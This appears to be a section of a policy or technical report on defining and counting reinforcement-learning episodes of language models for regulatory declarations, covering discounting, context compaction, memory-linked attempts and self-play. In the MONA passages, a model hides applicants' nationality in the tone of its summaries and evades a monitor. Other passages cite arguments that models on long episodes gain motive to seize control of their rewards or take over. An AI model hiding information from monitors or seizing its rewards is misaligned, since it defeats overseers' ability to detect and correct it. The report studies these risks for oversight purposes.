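Selection between versions of a model can reward behaviour over a longer period than any single update covers. Carlsmith imagines 1,000 agents that each play 100 games of StarCraft, with the developer keeping the one that does best in the last game. If an agent could sacrifice early games to do better in the final one, selection would favour it, even if each update were based on a single game. A developer that saves several versions of a policy and continues with the one that scores best on month-long projects does something similar on a smaller scale. Carlsmith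 notes that, depending on the details, this kind of selection may exert much weaker pressure than the updates themselves. That seems plausible for an occasional choice between saved versions, but less so for population-based training, which repeats the choice throughout the run.

### Tasks that never end

A policy could maintain a website indefinitely, with some reward every day and no final state. A discount factor below 1 then does the work of an ending. The weight of a reward k steps ahead is γᵏ, which falls to one half after

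k = ln 0.5 / ln γ

steps. This half-life is one reasonable measure of effective length. The distance at which the weight falls to 1% is another.

| Discount factor γ | Half-life in steps | Steps until the weight is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 458 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 4,603 |

If each step is one turn and takes two minutes, a discount factor of 0.99 halves the weight of a reward about every 2.3 hours and reduces it to 1% after about 15 hours. Without a critic, a cutoff also applies, because the software can credit only rewards that have already arrived.

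Yang and colleagues report that nearly all training frameworks for language models set γ to 1, so the reward has no half-life. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) describes a web search agent that is an exception. When its answer is correct and earns reward r, step i of T receives r × γ^(T−i), which encourages shorter searches. Moonshot does not give γ, but if it were 0.95, the half-life would be 13.5 steps. The first step of an average search, which has 23 steps, would get 32% of the reward, and the first step of a 50-step search would get 8%.

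A half-life can mislead in two ways. First, a developer can cancel the discount by giving larger rewards for late results. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 100 that arrives 458 steps ahead counts as much as a reward of 1 now, so an inspector also needs the size of the rewards. Second, the behaviour can last far longer than the half-life. Pardo and colleagues trained a robot with γ at 0.99, which gives a half-life of 69 steps, or about half a second. It kept hopping for two hours because staying upright always earns a reward soon.

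### A wording for "episode"

The full wording below adds these repairs to the two-part test:

An output and a reward belong to the same episode if the output can influence the reward and the reward is used to compute that output's advantage. If the advantage includes an estimate of later rewards, those rewards count as used too. If the developer keeps, copies or discards versions of the policy based on performance, the rewards behind that choice count as used in the advantage of every output since the previous choice. The length of an episode is the greatest distance, in turns and in hours, from an output to a reward that belongs with it. If estimates extend the episode without limit, the developer declares the half-life and the size of the largest rewards.

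Under this wording, the shop's episodes are 1,200 turns long, even though the harness restores the policy's computer every five days. Krueger's game with REINFORCE has episodes of one step. The hopping robot's episodes have no fixed length and a half-life of 69 steps.

The clause on selection misses some cases. Under it, population-based training with an interval of one step has episodes of one step, yet agents trained this way sometimes learned to cooperate. Krueger and colleagues designed their game as a diagnostic, so a regulator could ask a developer to run it with the same training software and settings as the declared run. If the agent learns to cooperate, something in the set-up carries incentives across the episode boundary. A result without cooperation is weaker evidence that no incentives cross it, because a large model in a rich environment has more ways to affect later tasks than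 an agent choosing between two moves.

### Long-range aims from short episodes

No count of episode length can account for an overseer who grades outputs by their predicted effects. The shop's developer could pay experienced managers to grade each turn by how much they expect it to raise profit over two seasons. If training credits each output with only its own grade, the declared length drops from 1,200 turns to one, but the policy may still learn to plan for both seasons.

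Carlsmith expects developers to need something like this. To train a model to maximize a company's profit over a year, they could let it act, wait a year and then reward it, but they would not have time to do that often. They could instead reward behaviour that is predicted to raise profit. Carlsmith deliberately leaves such predictions out of the incentivized episode, but notes that a perfect predictor would produce the same updates as waiting for the result. An imperfect predictor could do worse than waiting, because it might not distinguish a plan that makes the company successful from one that also does a lot of harm.

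*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, tests a training method built on this idea. The method rewards each step only for its immediate result plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later, so nothing that happens afterwards affects the step's advantage. The researchers propose it as a safety measure because it removes the model's incentive to use an early step to set up a later one that earns reward the developer did not intend.

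In one experiment, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then used the rewritten text to accept or reject it. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summary, for example by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The monitor for mentions of nationality did not detect this. With the one-step method, the model's decisions did not depend on nationality.

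The protection disappeared when the overseer's judgement depended on real results. Farquhar and colleagues graded each summary by passing it to a frozen copy of the model and scoring the copy's decision. The model soon learned to encode nationality again. The two-part test correctly places the summary and the decision in one episode, because the summary influences the decision and the decision's score enters the summary's advantage. A developer who described the run as "one step per episode" because the second model was frozen would be wrong under the wording above.

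A short episode, properly measured, is therefore evidence about how a policy could have learned its plans. Training did not reward schemes for succeeding over a long period, so any long-range plan it did reward had to look good to an overseer in advance. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the method removes an incentive for such schemes but does not guarantee that a model will avoid them, since it may pursue them for reasons its reinforcement learning never encouraged. A short episode is also weak evidence of how long the policy can keep working. In *When Greedy Wins* (2025), models trained on a simple gambling task still did well when it lasted six times longer than in training.

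A long episode is more informative because it shows that distant results did shape the policy. It also gives a reward-seeking model more to gain from interfering with its overseers. Carlsmith observes that a model trained on month-long episodes would have reason to support an attempt to seize control of its rewards if that would raise its reward within the month. Redwood Research argues that a model rewarded after one small task has little chance of taking over before the reward arrives, while one that treats its whole deployment as a single episode has much more time to do so.

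A developer who wants credit for short episodes should also hand over the instructions given to the human or automated grader. If the grader is instructed to make a judgement about next year's profit, the declaration should list "one year" next to "one turn".

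## Counting an episode whose context is truncated or reset

A harness may also split a rollout because the policy's context window is full. This window holds everything the policy reads or writes, and it limits how much text the policy can take into account at once. If each turn of a coding task adds 2,000 tokens, mostly file contents and test output, a 64,000-token window is full after 32 turns, and the task may need 150. The harness has to remove some text before the policy can continue, and each removal leaves a break in the log that a developer could call the end of an episode.

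### Ways to shorten a context

A larger context window only postpones the problem, and it requires more memory and computation. The model stores intermediate results for every token in its context in a key-value cache. Penaloza, Malenfant and colleagues (2026), in *KV-streams for Efficient Compaction in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, note that a single long rollout can take up memory that many shorter ones could have used. Computation grows even faster than memory, because the model compares each new token with all the earlier ones.

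Penaloza and colleagues tested four ways for a harness to reset the context. In compaction, the policy summarizes its earlier work and the harness drops the original text. The harness can also delete half the context without replacing it, keep the turns the policy chooses, or slide the window forward and drop only the oldest turns. In their software engineering runs, the harness reset the context every 30 turns. Other harnesses reset it when it reaches a set number of tokens, or let the model decide when to do so.

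### Training across summaries

*CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens to the reward when a rollout contains such resets. The Chinese company Z.ai used the paper's method in training GLM-5.2, a large open model. Li, Hou and colleagues tested the method on two smaller models, with context budgets of 64,000 and 80,000 tokens.

When fewer than 10,240 tokens of the budget remain, the harness adds a fixed instruction to summarize the work so far. The policy's summary covers the original request, the files it changed, the errors it met and what remains to be done. The harness then builds a new context from the system prompt, the summary and the last two turns, word for word, and the policy continues from there. This can happen at most three times in a rollout.

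The training software splits the rollout at each compaction into execution segments, which hold the text the policy generated while working on the task, and summary segments, which hold one summary each. A rollout with three compactions has four execution segments and three summary segments, and the software optimizes each of the seven separately. All seven get the same reward, which depends only on whether the finished task is correct.

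Suppose the policy gives 40 responses in each of the four windows and writes three summaries, for 163 turns in all. In this constructed case, a developer could choose among three episode lengths:

| What the developer calls an episode | Episodes | Turns in the longest |
|---|---|---|
| The whole rollout | 1 | 163 |
| One context window | 4 | 41 |
| One separately optimized segment | 7 | 40 |

ThePhrase "episodes of at most 64,000 tokens" would be true under the last definition, because no segment is longer than the context budget. Li and colleagues give the batch size in segments and the size of the whole run in rollouts. An inspector who adds up the turns in the four transcripts gets a third total, 169, because each rebuilt context repeats two earlier turns.

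A model with a small context budget can still have a large window. Z.ai's page for the model, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, lists a window of a million tokens for GLM-5.2. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, also uses this method. It reported in March 2026 that it trains its Composer model on chains of generations joined by summaries, and that it applies the final reward to every token the model produced in the chain.

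### How far away the final reward is

Optimizing the segments separately distorts credit, which bears directly on how to count them. The software places the shared reward at the end of every segment, so the result of an action in the first window seems to arrive when that window closes, although the policy still has three windows of work left. Li and colleagues found that this gives too much credit to early actions and summaries.

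The credit depends on distance because of how the software computes the advantage. A critic predicts the final reward at every token, and each token gets credit for the changes in prediction that follow it, up to and including the actual result. A change k tokens later counts at (γλ)ᵏ of its size, where γ is the discount factor and λ is a second setting, usually just below 1. Li and colleagues correct the distance by multiplying:

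corrected advantage = (γλ)ᴺ × advantage computed within the segment

N is the number of tokens the policy generated in all later segments of the rollout. If an action lies d tokens before the end of its segment, the final reward now reaches it with weight (γλ)ᴺ⁺ᵈ, as it would in an unsplit rollout.

Suppose γλ is 0.99995, an action comes 10,000 tokens before the end of its segment, and the policy generates 30,000 more tokens in later ones. Without the correction, the reward counts at 61% of its value. With it, the figure is 14%. (The correction is approximate. An exact calculation would pass changes in prediction back from one segment to the previous one, and the software could then no longer process the segments in parallel.)

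In the experiments γ was 1, so all the fading came from λ, which does not shorten the episode. The critic still predicts the final reward at full value, however far away it is, and λ only changes the balance between those predictions and the actual result.

The table gives results for GLM-4.5-Air, the larger of the two models. SWE-bench Verified consists of real bugs in Python projects, and Li and colleagues used 200 of them. Terminal-Bench 2.0 consists of command-line tasks.

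| Training | Context in the test | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 80,000 tokens, up to three compactions | 59.8% | 21.3% |
| Reinforcement learning without compaction, 80,000 tokens | The same | 62.5% | 23.6% |
| Reinforcement learning without compaction, 160,000 tokens | One window of 160,000 tokens | 64.0% | 22.1% |
| CompactionRL without the correction | 80,000 tokens, up to three compactions | 63.0% | 22.5% |
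| CompactionRL | The same | 66.4% | 26.2% |

Leaving out the correction lowered the score by 3.4 points on one test and 3.7 on the other, though the second difference is less certain because scores on that test varied by about two points between runs. The correction helps because a segment's result comes later, at the end of the rollout. If each segment were an episode, its result would arrive at the segment's own end and there would be no distance to correct. Removing the correction would not make the segments episodes either, because the final reward would still enter the advantage of every segment.

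The other half of the two-part test also holds, because what the policy does before a reset can change the outcome after it. Li and colleagues kept the model that did the work fixed and changed only the model that wrote the summaries, and success on SWE-bench Verified ranged from 49.0% to 55.5%. Files the policy has edited also stay edited, whatever the harness removes from the context.

Compaction improved the agent here, even compared with a context window twice as large, so a developer may adopt it just to improve performance. An inspector should not treat its use as a sign of evasion.

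### Resets inside a single line of reasoning

A reset can also happen where there are no tools and little or no environment. Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, trained a small model to solve mathematics problems using a method called Delethink. The model reasons for up to 8,000 tokens. The harness then clears the context and restores the problem, the first hundred or so tokens of the reasoning and the last 4,000, and the model continues. The model learns to write down, before the reset, what it will need afterwards.

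Each chunk after the first adds only 4,000 new tokens, because carried-over text fills the other half of its context. Five chunks therefore allow 8,000 + 4 × 4,000 = 24,000 tokens of reasoning. In a longer run, Aghajohari and colleagues allowed 23 chunks, or 96,000 tokens. Adding up the full contexts would give 40,000 and 184,000 tokens, because the carried-over text would be counted twice.

The model gets one reward, for the answer at the end of the last chunk, and every chunk shares the resulting advantage. Aghajohari and colleagues count each whole attempt as one episode. They sample eight attempts at each of 128 problems and report 1,024 episodes per step, though those attempts could contain as many as 5,120 chunks. A developer who declared each chunk as an episode would report episodes of 8,000 tokens whether the reasoning ran to 24,000 tokens or 96,000.

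A strong reason to train this way is that it takes less computing. Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that, for reasoning that averages about 95,000 tokens, Delethink needs 7 months of computing on one H100 chip, while training with a single growing context needs 27 months.

The turn count is of little use here. Under the wording given earlier, a turn lies within one context, so the longer run has up to 23 turns, even though the policy receives nothing new from outside in any of them. The number of tokens generated describes this kind of rollout better.

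### A separate signal for each summary

A single reward at the end of a long rollout gives little information about which of several summaries was good. In *RECAP*, Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026) therefore added a signal for each compaction. They reasoned that a good summary should leave the policy acting as it would have with the full history. After each compaction, the software takes the text the policy generated in the next window and calculates how probable each token would have been if the old context were still there.

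Both the summary and the actions after it receive credit from this comparison. A summary scores worse the more the two sets of probabilities differ. Each token after it gets

log [p(token | full history) / p(token | summary)]

which is positive if the policy would have been more likely to produce that token with the full history. The software adds the new signal to the ordinary advantage:

A_total = A_task + w × A_compaction

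The weight w was 0.1 for web research and 0.03 for software engineering. With a 32,000-token limit and at most three compactions, the signal raised accuracy from 58.2% to 62.8% on the research task and from 46.8% to 51.1% on SWE-bench Verified. Most of the gain depended on using both parts of the signal. Scoring the summaries alone lowered accuracy on the research task by 1.5 points.

The extra signal reaches only one summary and the window that follows it. Jiang and colleagues state that it does not pass from later compactions back to earlier ones. The task reward, however, still enters the advantage of every action and every summary in the rollout. This counts against any argument a developer might make that the extra signal's limited reach makes each compaction the start of a new episode.

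If a developer dropped the task reward and kept only the new signal, an episode would instead run from a summary to the end of the next window. The standard of comparison would still be the same policy with its full history, so if earlier training had given that policy long-range aims, the signal would teach it to keep pursuing them after a reset. The declaration would therefore have to describe the signal as well as its reach.

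Context windows linked by a summary should count as one episode even when the prompts describe them as the work of different agents. Jiang and colleagues ask the policy for a "handoff summary for another agent", and the rebuilt context attributes the earlier work to another agent. Taken literally, this would make each window a different agent's episode. But every window uses the same weights and shares the same result, and the tool for submitting an answer is described as "end the episode". Even if the windows were separate agents, the rule for sub-agents would add their steps together.

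### What survives a reset

Text deleted from a context can still influence the model. After a reset, most harnesses make the model process the remaining text from scratch. Penaloza and colleagues save that computation by keeping the stored results for the remaining tokens. The model computed those results while it could still see the deleted text, so they can carry information about it.

To test this, they told a model which of five fruits it had been assigned and had it write out numbers. The harness then deleted the assignment and asked the model to name the fruit. Nothing in the remaining text gave the answer. After reinforcement learning, the model could recall the fruit from the stored results every time, provided it had written enough numbers before the deletion. Recall was unreliable when it had written only 16 or 32 tokens.

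An inspector reading only the text would mistakenly see a clean break, so the log has to record whether the harness kept or recomputed the stored results at each reset.

The same technique changes the number of training samples. With ordinary resets, the software splits a rollout into several training traces. If it keeps the stored results, it trains on one continuous trace. Penaloza and colleagues found that performance was similar either way and that training was 1.2 to 11.3 times faster with the continuous trace. A developer's choice of software could thus change whether a rollout counts as one "episode" or several, with little effect on what the policy learns to do.

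### Long work from short episodes

Unlike the methods so far, *Reasoning Cache* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) does not share a final reward across resets, although its transcripts look much like Delethink's. The model reasons about a problem for up to 16,000 tokens and gives an answer. It then writes a short summary, the harness discards the reasoning, and the model tries again with only the problem and the summary. This can repeat for as many rounds as the user wants.

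In training, the software rewards each attempt only for its own answer. An attempt can influence the next one through the summary, but later rewards never enter its advantage. Each attempt is therefore a separate episode under the two-part test, and a developer could honestly declare a maximum of 16,000 tokens. An inspector could not tell this run from Delethink by reading the text and would have to check the rewards and advantages.

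Nevertheless, the trained model's accuracy on a November 2025 mathematics competition rose from about 40% with 16,000 tokens, the length of its training episodes, to nearly 70% with 512,000.

The untrained model already had some of that ability. With 192,000 tokens, it scored 56.7% by the same method, and the trained model scored 66.3%. Wu and colleagues also trained a version in the ordinary way, with episodes of 32,000 tokens, and it scored 60.2% when it worked in rounds. The model trained on shorter episodes, which scored 66.3%, therefore performed better at long range.

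Part of the explanation is where the episodes start. The software stores summaries and starts new attempts from them, so the policy can practise the tenth round without first working through the previous nine. Each pass through the data adds up to three rounds. After four passes, a 16,000-token attempt could complete a chain of reasoning up to 192,000 tokens long. On another competition, with a budget of 192,000 tokens, this store of summaries raised the gain from the second stage of training from about 4 points to 9.4.

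A cap on episode length would therefore not limit how long a model can usefully work. A developer could obey a 16,000-token limit and still train this model. *QED-Nano* (2026) applies the method to writing mathematical proofs, with short training rollouts that together cover the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of tokens. The Delethink model that trained on at most 24,000 tokens also kept improving up to 128,000.

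The cap would still restrict direct training in the willingness to give up reward now for reward later, which is the subject of Cohen and colleagues' argument. Wu and colleagues list as a limitation that their training gives the model no reason to do badly in one round in order to do better later, for example by exploring an approach that will help only after several more rounds. Short episodes don't directly train this willingness, even when they produce a model that can work for a long time.

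The method depends on each round making progress that fits in a summary, and Wu and colleagues expect it to do worse on problems that require a record of many failed attempts. Their training tasks were mathematics problems with answers a program can check. It is an open question whether the method would bring the same gains to an agent that runs commands for days, but a regulator would be unwise to assume it would not.

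Rewarding the summaries for the success of the next round would have lengthened the episode to include that round. Wu and colleagues tried this and the model got worse, apparently because a good summary of a very hard problem still received no reward. Short episodes were therefore the better engineering choice here, and a developer who chooses them is not being evasive.

### A counting rule for resets

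The wording below extends the rule for episodes and does not come from a published source:

A reset is any point at which the harness removes, shortens or replaces text in the policy's context, or continues the task in a new context or with a new model instance. A reset does not by itself end a rollout or an episode. The episode continues if the rule for episodes puts an output before the reset and a reward after it in the same episode. The developer measures distances along the whole chain of contexts, wherever the software places the reward. Each generated token counts once, where the policy first produced it, so copied text does not count again. Summaries written by the policy count as its output. If a rollout starts from a context that earlier attempts at the same task helped to produce, the developer also declares the number of tokens generated along that chain.

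The last sentence is for runs like *Reasoning Cache*, where short episodes begin from long starting points. It covers only a single task, so memory kept after a task ends must be handled separately.

The table applies the rule to the maximum settings in each run. The figures for CompactionRL and RECAP include text from the environment and are slightly too high because each new window repeats some text from the previous one.

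| Run | Largest context or chunk, in tokens | Windows in a rollout | Longest episode, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompactionRL, smaller model | 64,000 | 4 | 256,000 |
| RECAP | 32,000 | 4 | 128,000 |
| *Reasoning Cache* | 16,000 | 1 | 16,000, from starting points many rounds deep |
| Delethink, longer run | 8,000 | 23 | 96,000 |

Delethink has the smallest context window in the table, but its episodes are six times as long as those of *Reasoning Cache*. A regulator who accepted the largest context as a stand-in for episode length would wrongly conclude that *Reasoning Cache* has the longer episodes.

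## Counting episodes linked by memory

A harness can reset the environment after an attempt but keep what the policy learned. The log then shows several short episodes, each with its own start, end and score. To decide whether they count as one episode, an inspector has to check whether training credits earlier attempts for the results of later ones.

### Several episodes in one trial

In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained networks to learn new tasks quickly. The policy's memory is a set of numbers called the hidden state, which it updates at every step. The policy plays several episodes of the same task, such as finding a target in a maze. After each episode, the environment restarts and the policy receives a signal that the episode has ended, but its hidden state carries over. Duan and colleagues call this series of episodes a trial. The hidden state resets only when the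 next trial begins, with a new task.

Training maximizes the total reward over the whole trial. In the maze, each step subtracts 0.04 from the reward and reaching the target adds 1, so the best strategy is to explore efficiently in the first episode and go straight to the target afterwards. The reward from the second episode therefore reinforces exploration in the first.

In another experiment, the policy chose among slot machines with unknown odds, and each pull was an episode. With ten machines and 500 pulls, it won about 433 times per trial, compared with 249 for random choice and 437 for a method designed for this problem. A developer could accurately report that each episode lasted one step, even though training credited early pulls with wins up to 499 episodes later.

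Researchers also use "trial" and "episode" in opposite senses. In DeepMind's *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), an attempt is a "trial" of 10 to 40 seconds, and up to six trials make an "episode". The longest episode in this training lasts four minutes by DeepMind's definition and 40 seconds by Duan and colleagues'. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds another name, "meta-trajectory", for all the data from one trial.

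### How LaMer credits earlier attempts

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to a small language model in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*. Their method, LaMer, gives the policy up to three attempts at a task, all from the same starting state. After a failed attempt, the policy writes a reflection on what went wrong and a plan for the next attempt. The harness adds this reflection to the next prompt, by default along with the record of earlier attempts. The trial ends when an attempt succeeds.

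For an action at step t of attempt n, the return (the total reward credited to the action) is

G(n, t) = g(n, t) + Σ_{m>n} γ_trajᵐ⁻ⁿ · g(m, 0)

Here g(n, t) is the discounted reward from step t to the end of attempt n, g(m, 0) is the return of a whole later attempt m, and γ_traj is the discount between attempts. LaMer sets γ_traj to 0.6, so an action in the first attempt gets credit for 0.6 of the second attempt's return and 0.36 of the third's. A success earns a reward of 10, so if the policy fails twice and then succeeds, the first attempt's actions get 3.6, the second's get 6 and the third's get 10 (ignoring the discount within attempts). Training also reinforces the reflections, using the reward from the next attempt.

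This changes which behaviour training favours. Suppose one policy always guesses and has a 30% chance of success each time, while another spends the first attempt looking around, fails it, and then succeeds 90% of the time. If training scores each attempt alone, guessing earns an average of 3 in the first attempt and looking around earns 0. Under LaMer's formula, guessing earns 3 + 0.6 × 2.1 + 0.36 × 1.47 = 4.8, while looking around earns 0.6 × 9 + 0.36 × 0.9 = 5.7, so training favours giving up reward in one attempt to get more in the next. Cohen and colleagues' argument concerns the same trade-off over much longer periods.

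The table compares LaMer with the strongest ordinary training method in the paper. Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle and Webshop is a simulated shopping site.

| Task | Ordinary, first attempt | LaMer, first attempt | Ordinary, within three attempts | LaMer, within three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6% | 42.4% | 44.1% | 55.9% |
| MineSweeper | 52.0% | 44.1% | 55.1% | 74.4% |
| Webshop | 73.4% | 67.8% | 75.2% | 89.1% |

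Within three attempts, LaMer gained about 12 points on Sokoban, 19 on MineSweeper and 14 on Webshop. The paper's abstract swaps the last two figures. On MineSweeper and Webshop, LaMer did worse on the first attempt, as expected of a policy that uses that attempt partly to gather information.

Memory alone does not explain the gains. When Jiang and colleagues gave the ordinarily trained model the same kind of memory during testing, its success rate within three attempts rose to 47.9% on Sokoban and 60.4% on MineSweeper but fell to 74.0% on Webshop.

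### Why a simple form would miss the difference

For each task, LaMer generates eight trials of up to three attempts, and the ordinary method generates 24 independent attempts. Jiang and colleagues chose these numbers so that both methods use the same number of attempts per update, though LaMer may generate fewer because a trial stops after a success. With 16 Sokoban tasks in a batch, both developers could declare 384 episodes per update with the same maximum length, so a form that collects only the number and length of episodes could show identical figures for both runs. Under the earlier wording for episodes, an episode is one attempt in the ordinary run and a whole trial in LaMer's.

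Some differences would still show up elsewhere. The attempts in a trial have to run one after another, and LaMer took about twice as long to train. The prompt for a second attempt also contains the reflection on the first. But the harness doesn't have to keep the full record of earlier attempts. LaMer did better on all three tasks when it carried over only the reflections, reaching 80.5% on MineSweeper. A developer might drop the record for that reason alone, leaving a short piece of advice as the only visible link between two attempts. That advice would show that information passed between the attempts, but not whether credit did.

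### Rewarding improvement between attempts

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, use the same three attempts, the same discount of 0.6 and the same matching of eight trials to 24 independent attempts. But MAGE rewards each attempt for its improvement on the one before. If the results are r₁, r₂ and r₃, the three rewards add up to

r₁ + (r₂ − r₁) + (r₃ − r₂) = r₃

so the overall aim is to do well in the last attempt. On the shopping task, an attempt has at most 12 turns. Three attempts and two reflections make 38 turns, which is the longest episode under the earlier wording.

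MAGE's discount of 0.6 does not have the same effect as LaMer's. The return for the first attempt includes 0.6 of the second attempt's return, which already contains part of the third's, and then adds 0.36 of the third's again. Ignoring the discount within attempts, the formula as published credits the first attempt's outputs with

0.4 r₁ − 0.12 r₂ + 0.72 r₃

The third result counts for more than the first attempt's own result, and for twice as much as an inspector would expect from LaMer's formula. A declaration therefore needs the formula as well as the discount. (Rewarding improvement might seem to encourage the policy to fail at first on purpose, but r₁ still counts in its favour.)

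In Yang and colleagues' tests, MAGE reached 100% on the shopping task and 77.3% on Sokoban by the final attempt, compared with 79.7% and 71.9% for ordinary training. LaMer did worse than ordinary training, at 70.3% and 68.8%. Unlike in LaMer's own experiments, Yang and colleagues let the model reason at length before acting, so LaMer's advantage may depend on details like this.

Another version tested keeps the reflections but rewards each attempt only for its own result. Success still improved from one attempt to the next, though the final scores were lower. Because this version carries memory forward without passing reward back, each attempt could count as a separate episode with a disclosed link.

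However, if the software subtracts the average reward of all 24 attempts from each reward, a later success raises that average and slightly lowers the advantage of the earlier attempt whose reflection made the success possible. The two-part test then puts the attempts in one episode, because the later reward enters the earlier attempt's advantage, even though it lowers that advantage when it should raise it. A developer can avoid this by comparing first attempts only with other first attempts.

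*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* describes a training method that uses no discount between attempts, so an inspector would not find one. The method treats three attempts as one "trajectory", rewards the number of successes and gives every output in the trajectory the same advantage. The resulting ability carried over to games the model had not trained on. In Mastermind, a code-breaking game, the trained model succeeded on 59% of third attempts, compared with 27% before training and 21% after ordinary training on separate attempts.

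### Four ways to carry information forward

*A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides memory into internal memory, such as weights and hidden states, and external memory, such as text records and databases. This division helps an inspector look for links between episodes, but either kind of memory can connect episodes whether or not those episodes share credit.

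LaMer and MAGE link episodes through context. Episodes linked this way count as a single episode if rewards from later ones enter the advantages of outputs in earlier ones. Otherwise, the developer only has to disclose what carries over.

**Memory stores.** In *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025) train a policy on pairs of similar tasks. The policy writes functions while solving the first task, the harness saves them in a library, and the policy can call them in the second. The first task earns an extra reward of 1 if both tasks succeed and the second uses a function saved during the first. The software computes each task's advantage separately and applies no discount between the tasks. A single term in the reward function links the two tasks and makes them one episode. A rule limited to repeated attempts at the same task would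 not cover this case.

The library can also lower other declared counts, because a saved function combines several operations into one call. Wang and colleagues' agent averaged 12.1 steps per task, compared with 16.4 for an agent trained in the ordinary way without a library.

A memory store can also link episodes without shared credit. In *Memory as a Controlled Process*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) leave the language model unchanged and train a small controller to decide when to search, tidy or prune a store. The store lasts from task to task, but each decision gets credit only for the result of its own task. Tidying may help later tasks without being credited for it, so the developer should disclose the link and keep the tasks separate. Keeping them separate calls for some caution, because the controller keeps a running average of the reward for each choice. The Q-learning agents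 in Krueger and colleagues' game did something similar and sometimes learned to help their own next move.

For assistants that take notes across many conversations, the choice of reward can determine whether an episode is one session or dozens. *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* (2026) points out that a note from an early session may matter only for a much later question. Giving every note the final score rewards irrelevant notes and penalizes good ones that accompany a bad one. According to *MemBuilder* (2026), earlier methods used a single final reward even for conversations lasting dozens of sessions, which makes all those sessions one episode. *MemBuilder* instead tests the notes after each session with questions prepared in advance, so each session is its own episode. Those questions stand in for what a user might ask later, so the developer should include them in the declaration, as it would a grader's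 instructions.

**Files.** In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026), a policy learns to use ordinary files as memory, with rewards only for completing tasks. The files last for one episode, and the paper leaves memory across episodes to future work. A developer could add it by keeping the files between episodes. The link between episodes is easy to miss because a file of notes looks like any other file. For example, after the median repair, the policy might leave a note about the test program that helps with the next bug in the same project.

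If the developer scores each repair separately, the repairs are separate episodes, and the developer should disclose the link between them. If the developer scores the project after ten repairs and credits all ten with the result, they are one episode. Links can also arise by accident, such as when a program keeps running after a rollout, so the developer should disclose everything the harness does not restore.

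Under the two-part test, ordinary weight updates do not merge episodes, although they affect everything the policy does afterwards. If a rule counted them as memory, every training run would be one episode. A million unrelated arithmetic questions, each answered in one turn, would have the same declared length as a million turns spent managing one company, so the declared length would only measure the size of the run. Developers also have no reason to disclose ordinary updates as links, since every training run has them.

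In some methods, though, weights link an output to a later reward. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), a model reads a passage and writes its own training material about it. The software trains the model on this material, then tests it with questions without showing the passage. If the updated model does well, training reinforces the way it wrote the material. The writing and the test are therefore one episode, even though the weights changed in between. In a related experiment on visual puzzles, the model chose how to train itself on each puzzle. Reinforcement learning raised the share of its choices that led to a correct answer from 20% to 72.5%, though the test used only eight puzzles.

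| Channel | Later reward enters earlier advantages | Later reward does not enter them |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Merge (LaMer, MAGE) | Disclose (reflections kept, attempts rewarded separately) |
| Memory store | Merge (Wang and colleagues' skill library) | Disclose (*MemBuilder*'s notes) |
| Files | Merge (ten repairs scored together) | Disclose (each repair scored separately) |
| Weights | Merge (Zweiger and colleagues' training material and test) | Neither (ordinary updates) |

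### A counting rule for linked episodes

The wording below extends the rule for episodes and does not come from a published source:

A link is anything the policy can change in one episode that can affect a later one, including text, hidden states, memory stores, saved functions, files and running programs. The rule for episodes applies to influence that passes through a link, even if the episodes have different tasks or the software resets the environment between them. The episodes stay separate if no later reward is used to compute an earlier output's advantage. The developer then declares what the link carries and how many episodes it can connect. A change to the weights counts as a link only if a reward earned after the change is used to compute the advantage of an output that contributed to the change.

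The earlier rule for measuring length still applies. If a policy works through 100 tasks and each task gets credit only for itself and the next one, the episodes are two tasks long.

In the training code, an inspector should first look for the number of episodes the policy plays before its memory resets. The documentation for garage, an open-source library that includes RL², calls this setting n_episodes_per_trial in *Change how your algorithm samples (Implement a Custom Worker)*. Another version calls it n_paths_per_trial and gives a default of 2. A value above 1 shows that memory carries over from one episode to the next, but it doesn't show whether credit for rewards does too.

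The inspector can check whether credit passes between episodes by looking at the discount between them, which the LaMer and MAGE papers write as γ_traj. If it is above 0, later rewards are credited to earlier episodes. Even without this setting, credit can pass through the reward function or a shared advantage. To test for this, the inspector can take a stored batch, change the reward of a later episode and rerun the developer's advantage calculation. If the advantage of an earlier output changes, it depends on the later reward.

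## Counting self-play and environments with several agents

Two players in the same game affect each other's results with every move, and in self-play the same policy plays both sides. Suppose a policy plays a board game against itself for 40 moves, 20 by each side. Each side has its own context, and the harness inserts the opponent's latest move before each response. At the end, the winner's responses get a reward of 1 and the loser's get −1.

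A developer could describe this constructed game as one episode of 40 turns, because one policy made every move, or as two episodes of 20 turns each, because each player has its own context and reward. If a frozen earlier version of the policy plays one side, the developer can also treat the opponent as part of the environment and report one episode of 20 turns.

### How freezing an opponent halves the count

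The first two descriptions fit the same training. If the first player's reward is R, the second player's is −R, so a single result enters the advantage of all 40 responses, with its sign reversed for half. Every response can also influence that result. The game is therefore one episode under the two-part test, and its first move is 40 turns from the reward.

With the joint description, an inspector also needs the reward for each player. The two rewards always add up to zero, so a form that listed only the total reward per episode would show zero for every game, as if training rewarded nothing.

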